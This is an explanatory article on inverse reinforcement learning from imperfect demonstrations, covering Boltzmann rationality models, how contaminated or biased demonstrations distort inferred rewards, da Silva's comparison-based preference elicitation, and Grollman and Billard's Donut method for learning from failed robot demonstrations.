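# Learning reward functions from imperfect demonstrations, with and without quality labels

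## Why reward learning usually assumes good demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores states or actions, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write that function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could put numbers on those weights. Demonstrating how to drive is much easier. IRL takes demonstrations, recorded as sequences of states and actions, and looks for a reward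 function that would explain them.

The quality of the inferred reward depends on the quality of the demonstrated behaviour. A recording of a driver who missed an exit by accident can be identical to one of a driver who never meant to take it, even though the two drivers wanted different things. Most IRL methods deal with this by assuming that the demonstrator, the person or program that produced the recording, acted well or nearly so. This assumption has lasted because it serves a mathematical purpose.

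### The inverse problem

IRL borrows its setting from reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A reward function R completes the problem. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, and its value is the expected discounted total

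R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

over the states it passes through. IRL also relies heavily on Q(s, a), the expected discounted total for taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q.

An IRL program has all of this except R, and it has demonstrations instead. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior". Because the behavior is assumed to be optimal, each observation implies a set of inequalities. If the demonstrator took action a in state s, then Q(s, a) must be at least as large as Q(s, b) for every alternative b. The program rejects any reward function that violates one of these inequalities.

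Many reward functions satisfy the inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling a reward function that satisfies them gives another, because doubling does not change which actions are best. Other solutions are plausible alternative explanations of the behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir describe a small process in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one state, where the chosen action leads at random back to that state or to either of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed for this reason, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even unlimited demonstrations would not remove the ambiguity.

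To choose among the reward functions that make the observed policy optimal, Ng and Russell preferred one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This method assumes optimality twice, first to discard candidates and then to rank those that remain. If the demonstrator was mediocre, the method still searches for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's policy look as superior as possible.

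### Feature matching, maximum entropy and Bayes

Abbeel and Ng avoided having to identify the true reward function. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of known features of a state, R(s) = w · φ(s). In a driving task, φ might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where the vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. If a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the policy's value is within ε of the demonstrator's value for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the true weights.

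Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops once the margin has fallen to ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng guaranteed only that the learner would perform about as well as the demonstrator. They described an expert who is trying "without necessarily succeeding" to maximise the reward, so they did not require perfection. But a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations matches the failures along with the successes. Their calculation of how many demonstrations suffice covers only the sampling error in the average feature values, so recording more demonstrations makes the estimate more precise but does not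 correct for bad driving.

Feature matching also leaves slack, because many policies can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that imperfect demonstrations aggravate this: only mixtures of policies will match them, and many different mixtures do. They chose, among all the probability distributions over paths with the right feature expectations, the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no path beyond what the match requires. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

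P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) adds up the features along the path and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and likelihood grows exponentially with reward. To fit w, the program climbs the log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The slope of that climb is the feature totals in the data minus the totals that the current weights predict, so the climb ends when the two agree. This is feature matching again, now with a single stochastic policy as its answer.

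Bayesian IRL, which dates from 2007, keeps the ambiguity and measures it. Ramachandran and Amir put a prior probability distribution over reward functions and treated the demonstrator's actions as evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence to give a posterior distribution. For the likelihood of a single action they used

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

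with the sum running over all the actions b available in s. This is the Boltzmann model, after a formula from physics. Its parameter β, the inverse temperature, stands for reliability: at zero the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimum. The likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of these terms.

Ziebart and colleagues apply the same exponential form to whole paths instead of individual actions, which can produce different probabilities. For example, if two of three equally good routes share their first turning, the path version gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action version gives one half to the route with a different first turning and one quarter to each of the others.

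### One number for everybody's reliability

The Boltzmann model relaxes Ng and Russell's inequalities. If a demonstrated action falls short of the best one by a gap g under some reward function, the model gives that action a probability of at most exp(−βg) instead of ruling the reward function out. Ramachandran and Amir could therefore drop the assumption that the expert is infallible. They tested the method on two kinds of simulated imperfect expert, one whose training had stopped a little short of the optimum and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

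Standard methods tolerate errors in demonstrations, but only errors of a particular kind. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise the total of the reward to be recovered, follows one fixed policy, and errs at a rate that a single β describes. Under those conditions, the demonstrator makes errors that lose a lot of reward less often than errors that lose little, and chooses the best action in each state more often than any other.

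Researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it at a heuristic value, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Either way, β is the same in every term of the likelihood, so a careless demonstrator's choice gets the same weight as a careful one's in estimating the reward.

If β, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator, is too high, the learner gives mistakes too much weight. Suppose that the true reward of action A is 2.94 higher than that of action B, and somebody picks B. Under the true reward function, that choice has a probability of 1 in 20 when β is 1, 1 in 362 when β is 2, and 1 in 6,860 when β is 3. A handful of these mistakes can shift the posterior towards a false reward function that favours B. Ghosal and colleagues proved that the decline is exponential in general, and they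 also found in simulations that overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it. With a perfect demonstrator, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β is. A low β is therefore safer, but using it for everybody also gives less weight to skilled demonstrators.

Recent papers still make these assumptions. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues extended Bayesian IRL to raw video-game images with the same likelihood and one β per task. In their experiments, they gave the learner the β used to generate the demonstrations, which was 2 in small grid worlds, 3 in a simulated lunar landing, and 5 on a simulated highway. That is a fair way to test an inference algorithm, but no one knows the corresponding value for human volunteers. In November 2026, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* described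 IRL as a method that "assumes that expert behavior is optimal or near-optimal".

### How demonstrations go wrong

The Boltzmann model was designed for random slips, where a demonstrator with the right aim and plan occasionally jerks a hand or loses attention. Slips in different demonstrations are independent, so they tend to cancel out.

A demonstrator with a mistaken goal can still be highly skilled and consistent. Abbeel and Ng deliberately produced such data. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes at a time in several styles, including a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. They wanted to show that their algorithm could learn whatever style it was given, and it imitated both. The policy selected for the nice driver came from a collision weight of −0.0767, and the one for the nasty driver from a weight of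 +0.2340. If the nasty recording had been included in a data set for safe driving, nothing in the mathematics would have flagged it as a mistake.

A demonstrator with a systematic bias has the right goal, as with a slip, but errs consistently, as with a wrong goal. For example, a short-sighted planner undervalues distant consequences and so makes the same mistake every time the same situation comes up.

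Sparse noise is contamination in which most demonstrations are near-optimal and a few are badly wrong. It is common in real recordings. Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which gave them about 13,000 trips. Although the drivers were professionals working in their own city, the researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy before fitting anything. The clean data that the method assumes was partly a result of this filtering.

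A demonstrator can also have the right goal but fail to reach it, as when a robot arm drops the cup. A method that matches features treats the drop as behavior to reproduce. The same recording can be used as evidence of what to avoid, but only if it is labeled as a failure.

### What noise does to standard methods

*Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares several of these errors on the same task, crossing a 5-by-5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. For each setting, Perdikis generated 200 demonstrations, ran maximum-entropy IRL on them, computed the best policy for the recovered reward and checked whether it reached the goal, repeating this 100 times.

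Random slips did little damage. When the demonstrators replaced 70% of their moves with random ones, only 2 of the 100 recovered rewards failed to lead to the goal, and at 80%, 17 failed. Perdikis then distorted the policy itself, giving each state-action pair some probability of occurring at the wrong frequency, and used that one distorted policy to generate all 200 demonstrations. Failures now appeared at a probability of 5%, the lowest he tried, even though the recovered rewards differed from the clean ones by at most about 35%, compared with 120% under heavy random noise. The distance between two reward functions is evidently a poor guide to whether they lead to the same behaviour. Because errors shared by all the demonstrators don't average out, whether an error is repeated matters more here than how many errors there are.

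In the same experiment, every recovered reward led to the goal even when sparse noise corrupted 80% of the demonstrations, although the deviation from the clean reward grew linearly to a little over 60%. This is limited evidence that sparse noise is harmless, because the corrupted demonstrations were still clumsy routes to the goal. The corrupted demonstrators took the optimal step half the time and a wrong step the other half, and they had up to 25,000 steps to finish, which is effectively unlimited on such a small grid. Perdikis himself urged caution because he had tried only one severity of error. The test also included no demonstrator who was heading for a different corner.

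Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with specific biases and tested whether fitting β could compensate for those biases. They had each simulated person act on a known reward function, fitted β to the resulting behaviour, and used that β to infer an unknown reward. Compared with the default of 1, the fitted β reduced the loss for short-sighted demonstrators and for those fixated on the most intense moment of an experience. It did not reduce the loss for optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. In several settings, the fitted β still did much worse than a correct model of the bias. Fitting β also did better than the default in a study of seven people who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls.

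Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that a learner can do worse by treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy than by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. They also found that an irrational person, correctly modelled, can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. The harm therefore comes from modelling the behaviour wrongly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows how severe this mistake can be. In one example, a robot watches a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the choice for the worst possible one under the true reward, and moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

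Two papers examine how much error in the model of the person reward inference can tolerate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small, adversarially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that none of the usual models, including Boltzmann, describes real people, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the error to stay below a chosen threshold. Both results imply that how the errors are arranged matters at least as much as how many there are.

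### A contaminated data set, worked through

A very small IRL problem makes the mechanism visible. There is one state and two actions, A and B, each of which ends the episode, and β is 1. Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The Boltzmann model then says that a demonstrator picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and the best-fitting d is the one that makes this equal to the share of A in the data:

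d = ln(share of A / share of B).

Maximum-entropy IRL gives the same number, since the only feature to match is how often A occurs. Good demonstrators choose A 95% of the time, so the fitted reward difference is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19, about 2.94.

If 10% of the choices come from people who want the opposite and choose A only 5% of the time, the share of A falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the fitted difference falls to ln(0.86 / 0.14), about 1.82. The last column of the table shows the results when people who toss a coin take their place.

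| Contaminated share of the data | Share of A, opposed minority or majority | Fitted d, opposed | Fitted d, coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 2.25 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 | 0.75 |

Demonstrators who choose by coin toss weaken the inferred preference for A but cannot reverse it. If 50% of the demonstrators have the opposite goal, the preference disappears, and at 60% the method ranks B above A.

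The error in d can change an agent's decisions well before that point. An agent that only has to pick A or B will pick A at any positive d, but agents usually have to weigh rewards against each other. If reaching A takes a detour that lowers total reward by 2, an agent using the clean estimate of 2.94 will take the detour, but one using the estimate of 1.82 from 10% contaminated data will not.

More data of the same kind does not correct the estimate of d. With 1,000 choices at 10% contamination, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.64 to 1.99, and the true value is already far outside it. With 10,000 choices, the interval is narrower but still centered near the wrong value.

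Changing β does not help either. The data determine only the product of β and d, so cutting β to about 0.62 would bring the estimate back up to 2.94. But suppose the same people also choose between C and D, and each of them picks C 95% of the time. The true differences for the two questions are equal, but the fitted ones are 1.82 and 2.94. A new β rescales both and leaves their ratio wrong. To correct the ratio, a method has to treat some of the people, or some of their choices, differently from the rest.

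### Where knowledge of quality can come from

One family of methods gets that knowledge from quality labels, which are any information from outside the demonstrations about how good they are. Someone may say which of two demonstrations is better, mark an attempt as a success or a failure, give it a score, or state a limit on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best. In the example with A and B, one reliable report that a person had misunderstood the task would let the learner ignore that person's choices, or even treat them as evidence for the opposite. Labels take effort to collect, and they can also be wrong.

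The other family, unaided methods, infers which demonstrations to trust from the demonstrations alone. These methods can judge anything from a whole demonstrator down to a single action, as Zheng, Liu and Ni did in 2014. The pooled total of 86% A does not help them, since one slightly unreliable population would produce the same figure. Individual records are more useful because, if each person chooses twenty times, the good demonstrators pick A about nineteen times and the others about once, which makes the two groups easy to see. The counts do not show which group is good, so an unaided method has to add an assumption, most simply that good demonstrators are in the majority. That assumption gives the right answer with 10% contamination, but with 60% the method discards the good demonstrators and learns a strong preference for B.

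## An evaluator who compares policies: Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate a task well, but a person may still be able to recognise the better of two attempts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (2006), da Silva, Reali Costa and Lima relied only on such judgements for information about the reward. Their evaluator compares two policies and says which is better, or that they are equally good, without knowing the best policy or being able to write down a reward function.

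The learner has a model of the environment and can compute an optimal policy for any reward function, so it proposes the policies itself and needs no demonstrations. The quality labels apply to these proposed policies, so the method cannot be used to sort existing recordings of mixed quality. However, the setting makes it easy to see how much the learner can infer about a reward function from a single comparison.

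### From answers to constraints

As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the value of a policy π is w · μ(π), the weighted sum of its feature expectations. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. When the features are quantities to minimize, each weight enters the sum with a minus sign. With three features, the possible weight vectors form a triangle whose corners each put all the weight on one feature.

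If the evaluator prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂, the weights must satisfy

w · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)) > 0.

This inequality is linear in w, so it cuts the triangle along a straight line and discards everything on one side. If the evaluator calls the two policies equal, only the line itself remains. After several answers, the surviving weights form a smaller polygon or, with more features, a polyhedron. The Incremental Feasibility Algorithm uses the corners of that region to choose its questions:

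1. Find the corners of the region that satisfies all the constraints so far.
2. For each pair of corners, compute the optimal policy under each of the two weight vectors, along with its feature expectations.
3. Ask the evaluator which of the two policies is better, and write the answer as a linear constraint.
4. Add one of the new constraints to the list and start again. Stop when no answer gives a constraint that is linearly independent of the existing ones.

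A strict preference always eliminates a corner. Each policy in the comparison is optimal under the weights of the corner it came from, so under those weights it is at least as good as the other policy. When the evaluator rejects a policy, the answer therefore rules out that corner's weights.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a robot should take as few steps and pass through as few doors as possible. Let the penalty be w for each step and 1 − w for each door, with w between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Policy A takes 6 steps and passes through no doors, for a total penalty of 6w. Policy B takes 3 steps and passes through one door, for a total of 3w + (1 − w), or 2w + 1. If an evaluator prefers A, they consider one door worse than three steps. Then 6w < 2w + 1, so w is below 0.25, which rules out three quarters of its possible range.

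A third policy shows why the algorithm works in rounds. Policy C takes 1 step and passes two doors, so its cost is 2 − w. At the start, w can be anything from 0 to 1. C is best at w = 1, where only steps matter, and A is best at w = 0, where only doors matter, so the first question compares A with C. If the evaluator prefers A, then w < 2/7, or about 0.286. At this new corner, B has the lowest cost, 1.57 against 1.71 for A and C. The next question therefore compares A with B, and if the evaluator prefers A again, the upper limit on w falls to 0.25.

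A is now the best policy for every remaining weight, so the algorithm stops. The weight w could still be 0.05 or 0.2, but both values lead to the same behaviour.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Da Silva and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the right policy if some weight vector ranks all the policies exactly as the evaluator does. When the algorithm stops, every weight vector in the remaining region has an optimal policy that the evaluator ranks at least as high as any other. The proof uses the fact that, with linear rewards, a policy that is optimal under two weight vectors is also optimal under any weighted average of them. Once all the corners of the region share an optimal policy, apart from ties, that policy is optimal throughout the region. The region includes the evaluator's own weights because they satisfy every constraint.

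The guarantee covers the policy in the environment where the learning took place, but not the weights. Later methods for eliciting preferences also often stop before identifying a single set of weights. According to *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025), the dominant methods in that field shrink a polyhedron of weights until all the remaining weights give the same solution.

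The theorem has demanding conditions. The evaluator's ranking must be linear in the features, the learner must know and measure those features, and every answer must be correct. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of questions. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit for a very similar setting. With k objectives, and a user who cannot perceive value differences smaller than ε, its method needs on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons. The method mixes the better of two policies with a policy of doing nothing, and adjusts the mixture until the user cannot tell it from the worse policy. The proportions of the mixture give the ratio of the two policies' values, and enough of these ratios approximately determine the user's weights on the objectives. Shao and colleagues also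 assumed noiseless answers.

Another condition is that the evaluator judges each policy by its average over everything that might happen. A person who watches one run of each policy doesn't see that average. Shao and colleagues give the example of one policy that produces either a good or a bad result at random and another that always produces a mediocre one. Comparing a single run of each can't show which policy a user prefers. They proved that k + 1 suitably weighted trajectories are enough to represent a policy's value exactly, so a user could compare a subway ride that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise.

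After their 2006 method, da Silva, Lima and Reali Costa tried letting the evaluator watch actual behaviour. *Eliciting preferences over observed behaviours based on relative evaluations* (2007) presents an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy if the number of trials of each behaviour tends to infinity, but they conceded that it required "too many evaluations".

### Three robots and two objectives

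The 2006 experiment took place in a simulated building with rooms, staircases and doors that open in only one direction. A robot had to bring a victim to any exit. The robot called the Crawler could use stairs and push doors. The Puller could push or pull doors but could not climb stairs, and the Walker could neither climb stairs nor open doors. The features counted steps, doors and stairs, all undesirable because moving an injured person through narrow or steep places can do harm.

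The evaluator was a formula that computed the weighted difference between two policies' feature expectations and reported its sign without error, so the experiment met the theorem's conditions by construction. The weights for steps, doors and stairs were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75 under the first objective, which made some doors worth using as shortcuts, and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 under the second, which did not. The experiment could show how many questions the algorithm needs and whether the learned reward is useful to another robot, but not whether people can answer the questions.

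After each run, the researchers averaged the corners of the final region to get one weight vector and gave it to all three robots. The last three columns of the table show how well each robot's resulting policy scored under the evaluator's true weights. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Objective | Source of the weights | Queries | Walker | Puller | Crawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluator's true weights | – | −0.852 | −0.794 | −0.745 |
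| 1 | Learned by the Walker | 3 | −0.852 | −0.801 | −0.764 |
| 1 | Learned by the Puller | 28 | −0.852 | −0.794 | −0.745 |
| 1 | Learned by the Crawler | 15 | −0.852 | −0.794 | −0.745 |
| 2 | Evaluator's true weights | – | −0.774 | −0.768 | −0.681 |
| 2 | Learned by the Walker | 3 | −0.774 | −0.870 | −0.793 |
| 2 | Learned by the Puller | 15 | −0.774 | −0.768 | −0.681 |
| 2 | Learned by the Crawler | 10 | −0.774 | −0.774 | −0.681 |

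Every robot reached its optimum with the weights it had learned. The Puller's weights also let the other two robots reach their optima, and the Puller fell less than 1% short of its optimum under the second objective when it used the Crawler's weights.

The weights learned from the Walker worked poorly for the others. They were 0.338, 0.333 and 0.329 for both objectives, almost exactly the centre of the starting triangle. Doors and stairs made no difference to what the Walker could do, so the evaluator's answers about its policies contained almost no information about either. Under the second objective, the Walker's reward led the Puller to score 13% worse than its optimum and the Crawler 16% worse. Both scored worse than the Walker, although they could do everything it could. This is likely because a door counts as about one step under the Walker's weights but three under the evaluator's.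 Under the first objective, where a door counts as only one and a half steps under the evaluator's weights, the losses were below 3%.

Even the successful weights were fairly inaccurate. Under the first objective, the evaluator penalized stairs 7.5 times as heavily as steps, but the ratio was only 1.6 in the Puller's weights and 3.6 in the Crawler's. The building's layout hid the error because robots in many of the rooms had to use stairs however heavily stairs were penalized.

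### Query counts and human evaluators

The number of queries is a natural measure of labelling effort, since the evaluator must attend to each one. It has to be considered alongside how useful the learned reward is. The Walker needed the fewest queries because it had the least to learn, and its reward was the least useful elsewhere.

The counts may also be higher than necessary. Sets of 3, 5, 6 and 8 items contain 3, 10, 15 and 28 pairs, which suggests that the evaluator compared every pair in a growing set of policies. If so, a consistent evaluator's 28 answers all follow from a ranking of eight policies, which takes at most 17 comparisons to build by inserting the policies one at a time with binary search.

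Redundant questions would have some value with a human evaluator, who makes mistakes. The 2006 algorithm treats every answer as final. In the example with steps and doors, suppose that the true step weight is 0.2 and the evaluator mistakenly prefers B to A in the second question. The remaining weights then run from 0.25 to 0.286, which excludes the true weight, and the robot adopts B at a cost of 1.4 instead of 1.2. The algorithm cannot detect the mistake, because the two answers do not contradict each other. An evaluator who errs independently in one answer out of twenty has only a 24% chance of answering 28 questions without an error. The questions also tend to become harder as the region shrinks, because the policies being compared become more alike.

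One remedy is to lower the probability of weights that disagree with an answer instead of deleting them. Da Silva's doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo, *Extração de preferências por meio de avaliações de comportamentos observados* (2009), did this with 186 candidate preference functions and 150 simulated users, some of them noisy, who compared observed runs. After ten questions, the chosen policy had an average value of 0.612 for users with consistent preferences and 0.610 for the noisiest ones. The best available policies averaged 0.613, and the average candidate policy scored 0.496. Tolerating errors therefore need not take many more questions, at least when the simulated mistakes are of the kind the learner expects. It is still common to assume error-free answers, as *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) does explicitly.

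Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) put questions of this type to real people in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Volunteers compared the overall results of hypothetical heart allocation policies on six measures, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that donor hearts travel. Their algorithm also rules out weights after each comparison, but it has a bound on the expected number of queries. The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Those who gave up did so after 8.3 on average, fewer than the Puller or the Crawler needed to converge in any of the rescue runs.

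Each participant who finished then answered ten more questions, and the linear weights fitted to that person predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without the cases that participants called too close to judge. Some of the wrong predictions must come from participants' slips, and others may come from preferences that no weighted sum can express. To look for such preferences, Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the best of these predictors reached 79.2%, against 82.3% for the linear weights. This is only mild support for the linear assumption, because it rests on 130 answers and the language models may have used the explanations badly. The assumption that people answer without error looks much less safe. In simulations with noisy answers, a rival algorithm with a near-optimal number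 of queries lost the most accuracy, and the researchers' own method had 30% less error for nearly the same number of questions.

The central inequality in the 2006 method does not depend on who produced the two policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) derives the same kind of linear constraint from knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by some margin, and Brown and colleagues used comparisons of recorded trajectories in 2019. With recordings, the learner can only use comparisons of existing behaviour, so it cannot construct the pair of policies that would best separate the remaining weights.

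## Demonstrations known to have failed: Grollman and Billard, 2011

Da Silva's evaluator could pick the better of two poor policies. A person who fails every time they try to show a robot a task provides less information, just a few recordings and the knowledge that none of the attempts worked. Researchers usually discard such recordings and keep demonstrating until an attempt succeeds. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) asked what a robot could learn from the failures.

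Grollman and Billard (2012) pointed out in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* that discarding failures takes effort or money that papers seldom report. Somebody has to practise until they master the task, or pay an expert who already has. That hardly matters for picking up a block, but it does for riding a unicycle or flying a helicopter through aerobatics. Learning from failures also had a precedent in developmental psychology. In a 1995 experiment, Andrew Meltzoff found that 18-month-old children could learn a task after watching only failed attempts.

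A failed attempt shows what to avoid. It also shows roughly where to look, because the person was trying to succeed and probably came fairly close. Differences between several attempts suggest how widely to search. These last two inferences assume that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct each failure, as Grollman and Billard (2011) state explicitly in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*. Parts of the motion that stay the same in every attempt are then probably right, since the person saw no reason to change them, while parts that keep changing are probably wrong in every attempt.

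The assumptions exclude a demonstrator with a different goal or a systematic bias. A biased demonstrator's attempts would agree with each other, so the robot would copy the shared mistake.

### A distribution with a hole in it

Each recording contains the robot's joint positions and velocities over time as a person guides its arm. The controller is a rule that gives a velocity for every position. To build it, Grollman and Billard fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the positions and velocities together. They chose the number of distributions using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. For any position, the model gives a probability distribution over velocities.

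With successful demonstrations, the robot can move at the mean of that distribution. This makes sense if the recorded velocities scatter evenly around a correct one. If all the attempts failed, the mean may be exactly what the robot should avoid, so the method replaces each bell with a Donut distribution:

D(x) = γN(x | μ, Σ/r_α²) − (γ − 1)N(x | μ, Σ/r_β²).

N is the Gaussian density with mean μ, Σ is the variance of the original Gaussian, and r_α and r_β set the widths of the two new ones. With γ = 2, the value used in the experiments, the formula doubles a wide Gaussian and subtracts a narrower one with the same centre. The total probability is still 1, but the density is low at the centre and the most probable velocities lie on either side. The name is a pun on "do not", according to EPFL's *When robots learn from our mistakes* (2011).

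An exploration parameter ε, between 0 and 1, controls the shape. At 0, the distribution peaks at the mean, as a Gaussian does, and the robot imitates. At 1, the density at the mean is zero and the peaks are as far away as a preset limit allows. The human attempts determine ε at each position:

ε = 1 − 1 / (1 + V),

where V is the size of the variance in the velocities there.

In an example with a single joint, one bell, and a limit of three standard deviations, the attempts at some position might have velocities with a standard deviation of 0.5. V is then 0.25 and ε is 0.2. The most probable velocities are only 0.23 away from the mean, so the robot nearly copies the human. If the standard deviation is six times as large, at 3, ε rises to 0.9 and the most probable velocities are 6.9 away from the mean, which is thirty times as far. V also depends on the units, because it is not a ratio. Unless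 someone rescales the data, a robot that records its motion in degrees will explore more than one that records it in radians.

The choice of bells can matter even more. Suppose one person pushes at a velocity of 2, which is too slow, and another at 8, which is too fast. If the mixture gives each attempt its own bell with a variance of 1, the two Donuts overlap in the middle. The density at 5 is 0.127, about five times the density at either failed velocity and nearly twice the highest density below 2 or above 8. If a single bell covers both attempts, the hole is centered on its mean of 5, a velocity nobody has tried, and the most probable velocities are −2.5 and 12.5. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes the 2011 method as needing a person to sort the failures into overshoots and undershoots. Sorting would determine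 how to group the attempts, but it would require a second label on each one. The 2012 account has no such step and leaves the grouping to the fitting procedure.

### Trying until something works

The robot learns in a loop:

1. Fit the mixture to the failed human attempts.
2. At each time step, start from the current velocity, climb to a nearby peak of the Donut mixture and move at the velocity found there.
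3. If the trial fails, add it to the data and update the mixture.
4. Repeat until a trial succeeds.

A random starting point makes the trials differ, and starting each later search from the last velocity keeps the motion smooth. The loop has no representation of the task. In the experiments, a human observer stopped the robot when it succeeded, so the method must be told whether each trial succeeded, as well as that the demonstrations failed. Ackerman writes in *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures* that the robot is "just trying different things until it accomplishes the objective", and he corrected the article to make clear that the robot could not infer the overall goal.

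The result is a controller rather than a reward function. Da Silva's Crawler could use the weights learned by the Puller to plan for its own body. A Donut controller contains only velocities for one arm in one arrangement of the equipment, so anyone who moves the basket has to start again.

Grollman and Billard tested the method on two single-joint tasks. In one, the robot had to hit a foam block that stuck out over the edge of a table so that it flipped up and stood on end. The block fell back if it had too little momentum and toppled over if it had too much. In the other, the robot hit a catapult to launch a ball into a basket on the opposite wall. Each training set contained two failed attempts by lab members. The robot stood the block up after an average of 4.2 trials across ten training sets, and hit the basket after an average of 6.7 trials across three sets.

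The researchers did not compare these averages with a baseline, although they argued that random exploration was unlikely to find velocities accurate enough for either task. In a second test, which used cameras to score each trial, they compared their approach with PoWER, a reinforcement learning algorithm that averages the parameters of earlier trials, weighted by score, and adds random noise. The block's score depended on how close it came to upright or, if it went over, how fast it was rotating as it passed upright. The ball's score depended on how far above or below the basket's rim it struck the wall. The table gives the mean number of trials needed, with standard deviations where available.

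| Learner | Block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, success signal only | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, scored trials | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 7.67 ± 0.58 |
| PoWER, scored trials | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 11.00 ± 5.29 |
| Humans | 5.2 ± 3.11 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

The two algorithms' averages are too close to rank with so few training sets, but Donut was far more consistent. Grollman and Billard attributed this to Donut concentrating its exploration on the parts of the motion where the human was unsure, while PoWER varies every part equally. PoWER also started at a disadvantage, because researchers normally initialise it with a successful demonstration. Surprisingly, the scores did not help Donut.

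The comparison with humans favors the robot because the robot's count omits the two human failures it started from. Adding them brings its total to 6.3 attempts for the block, compared with 5.2 for a person working alone.

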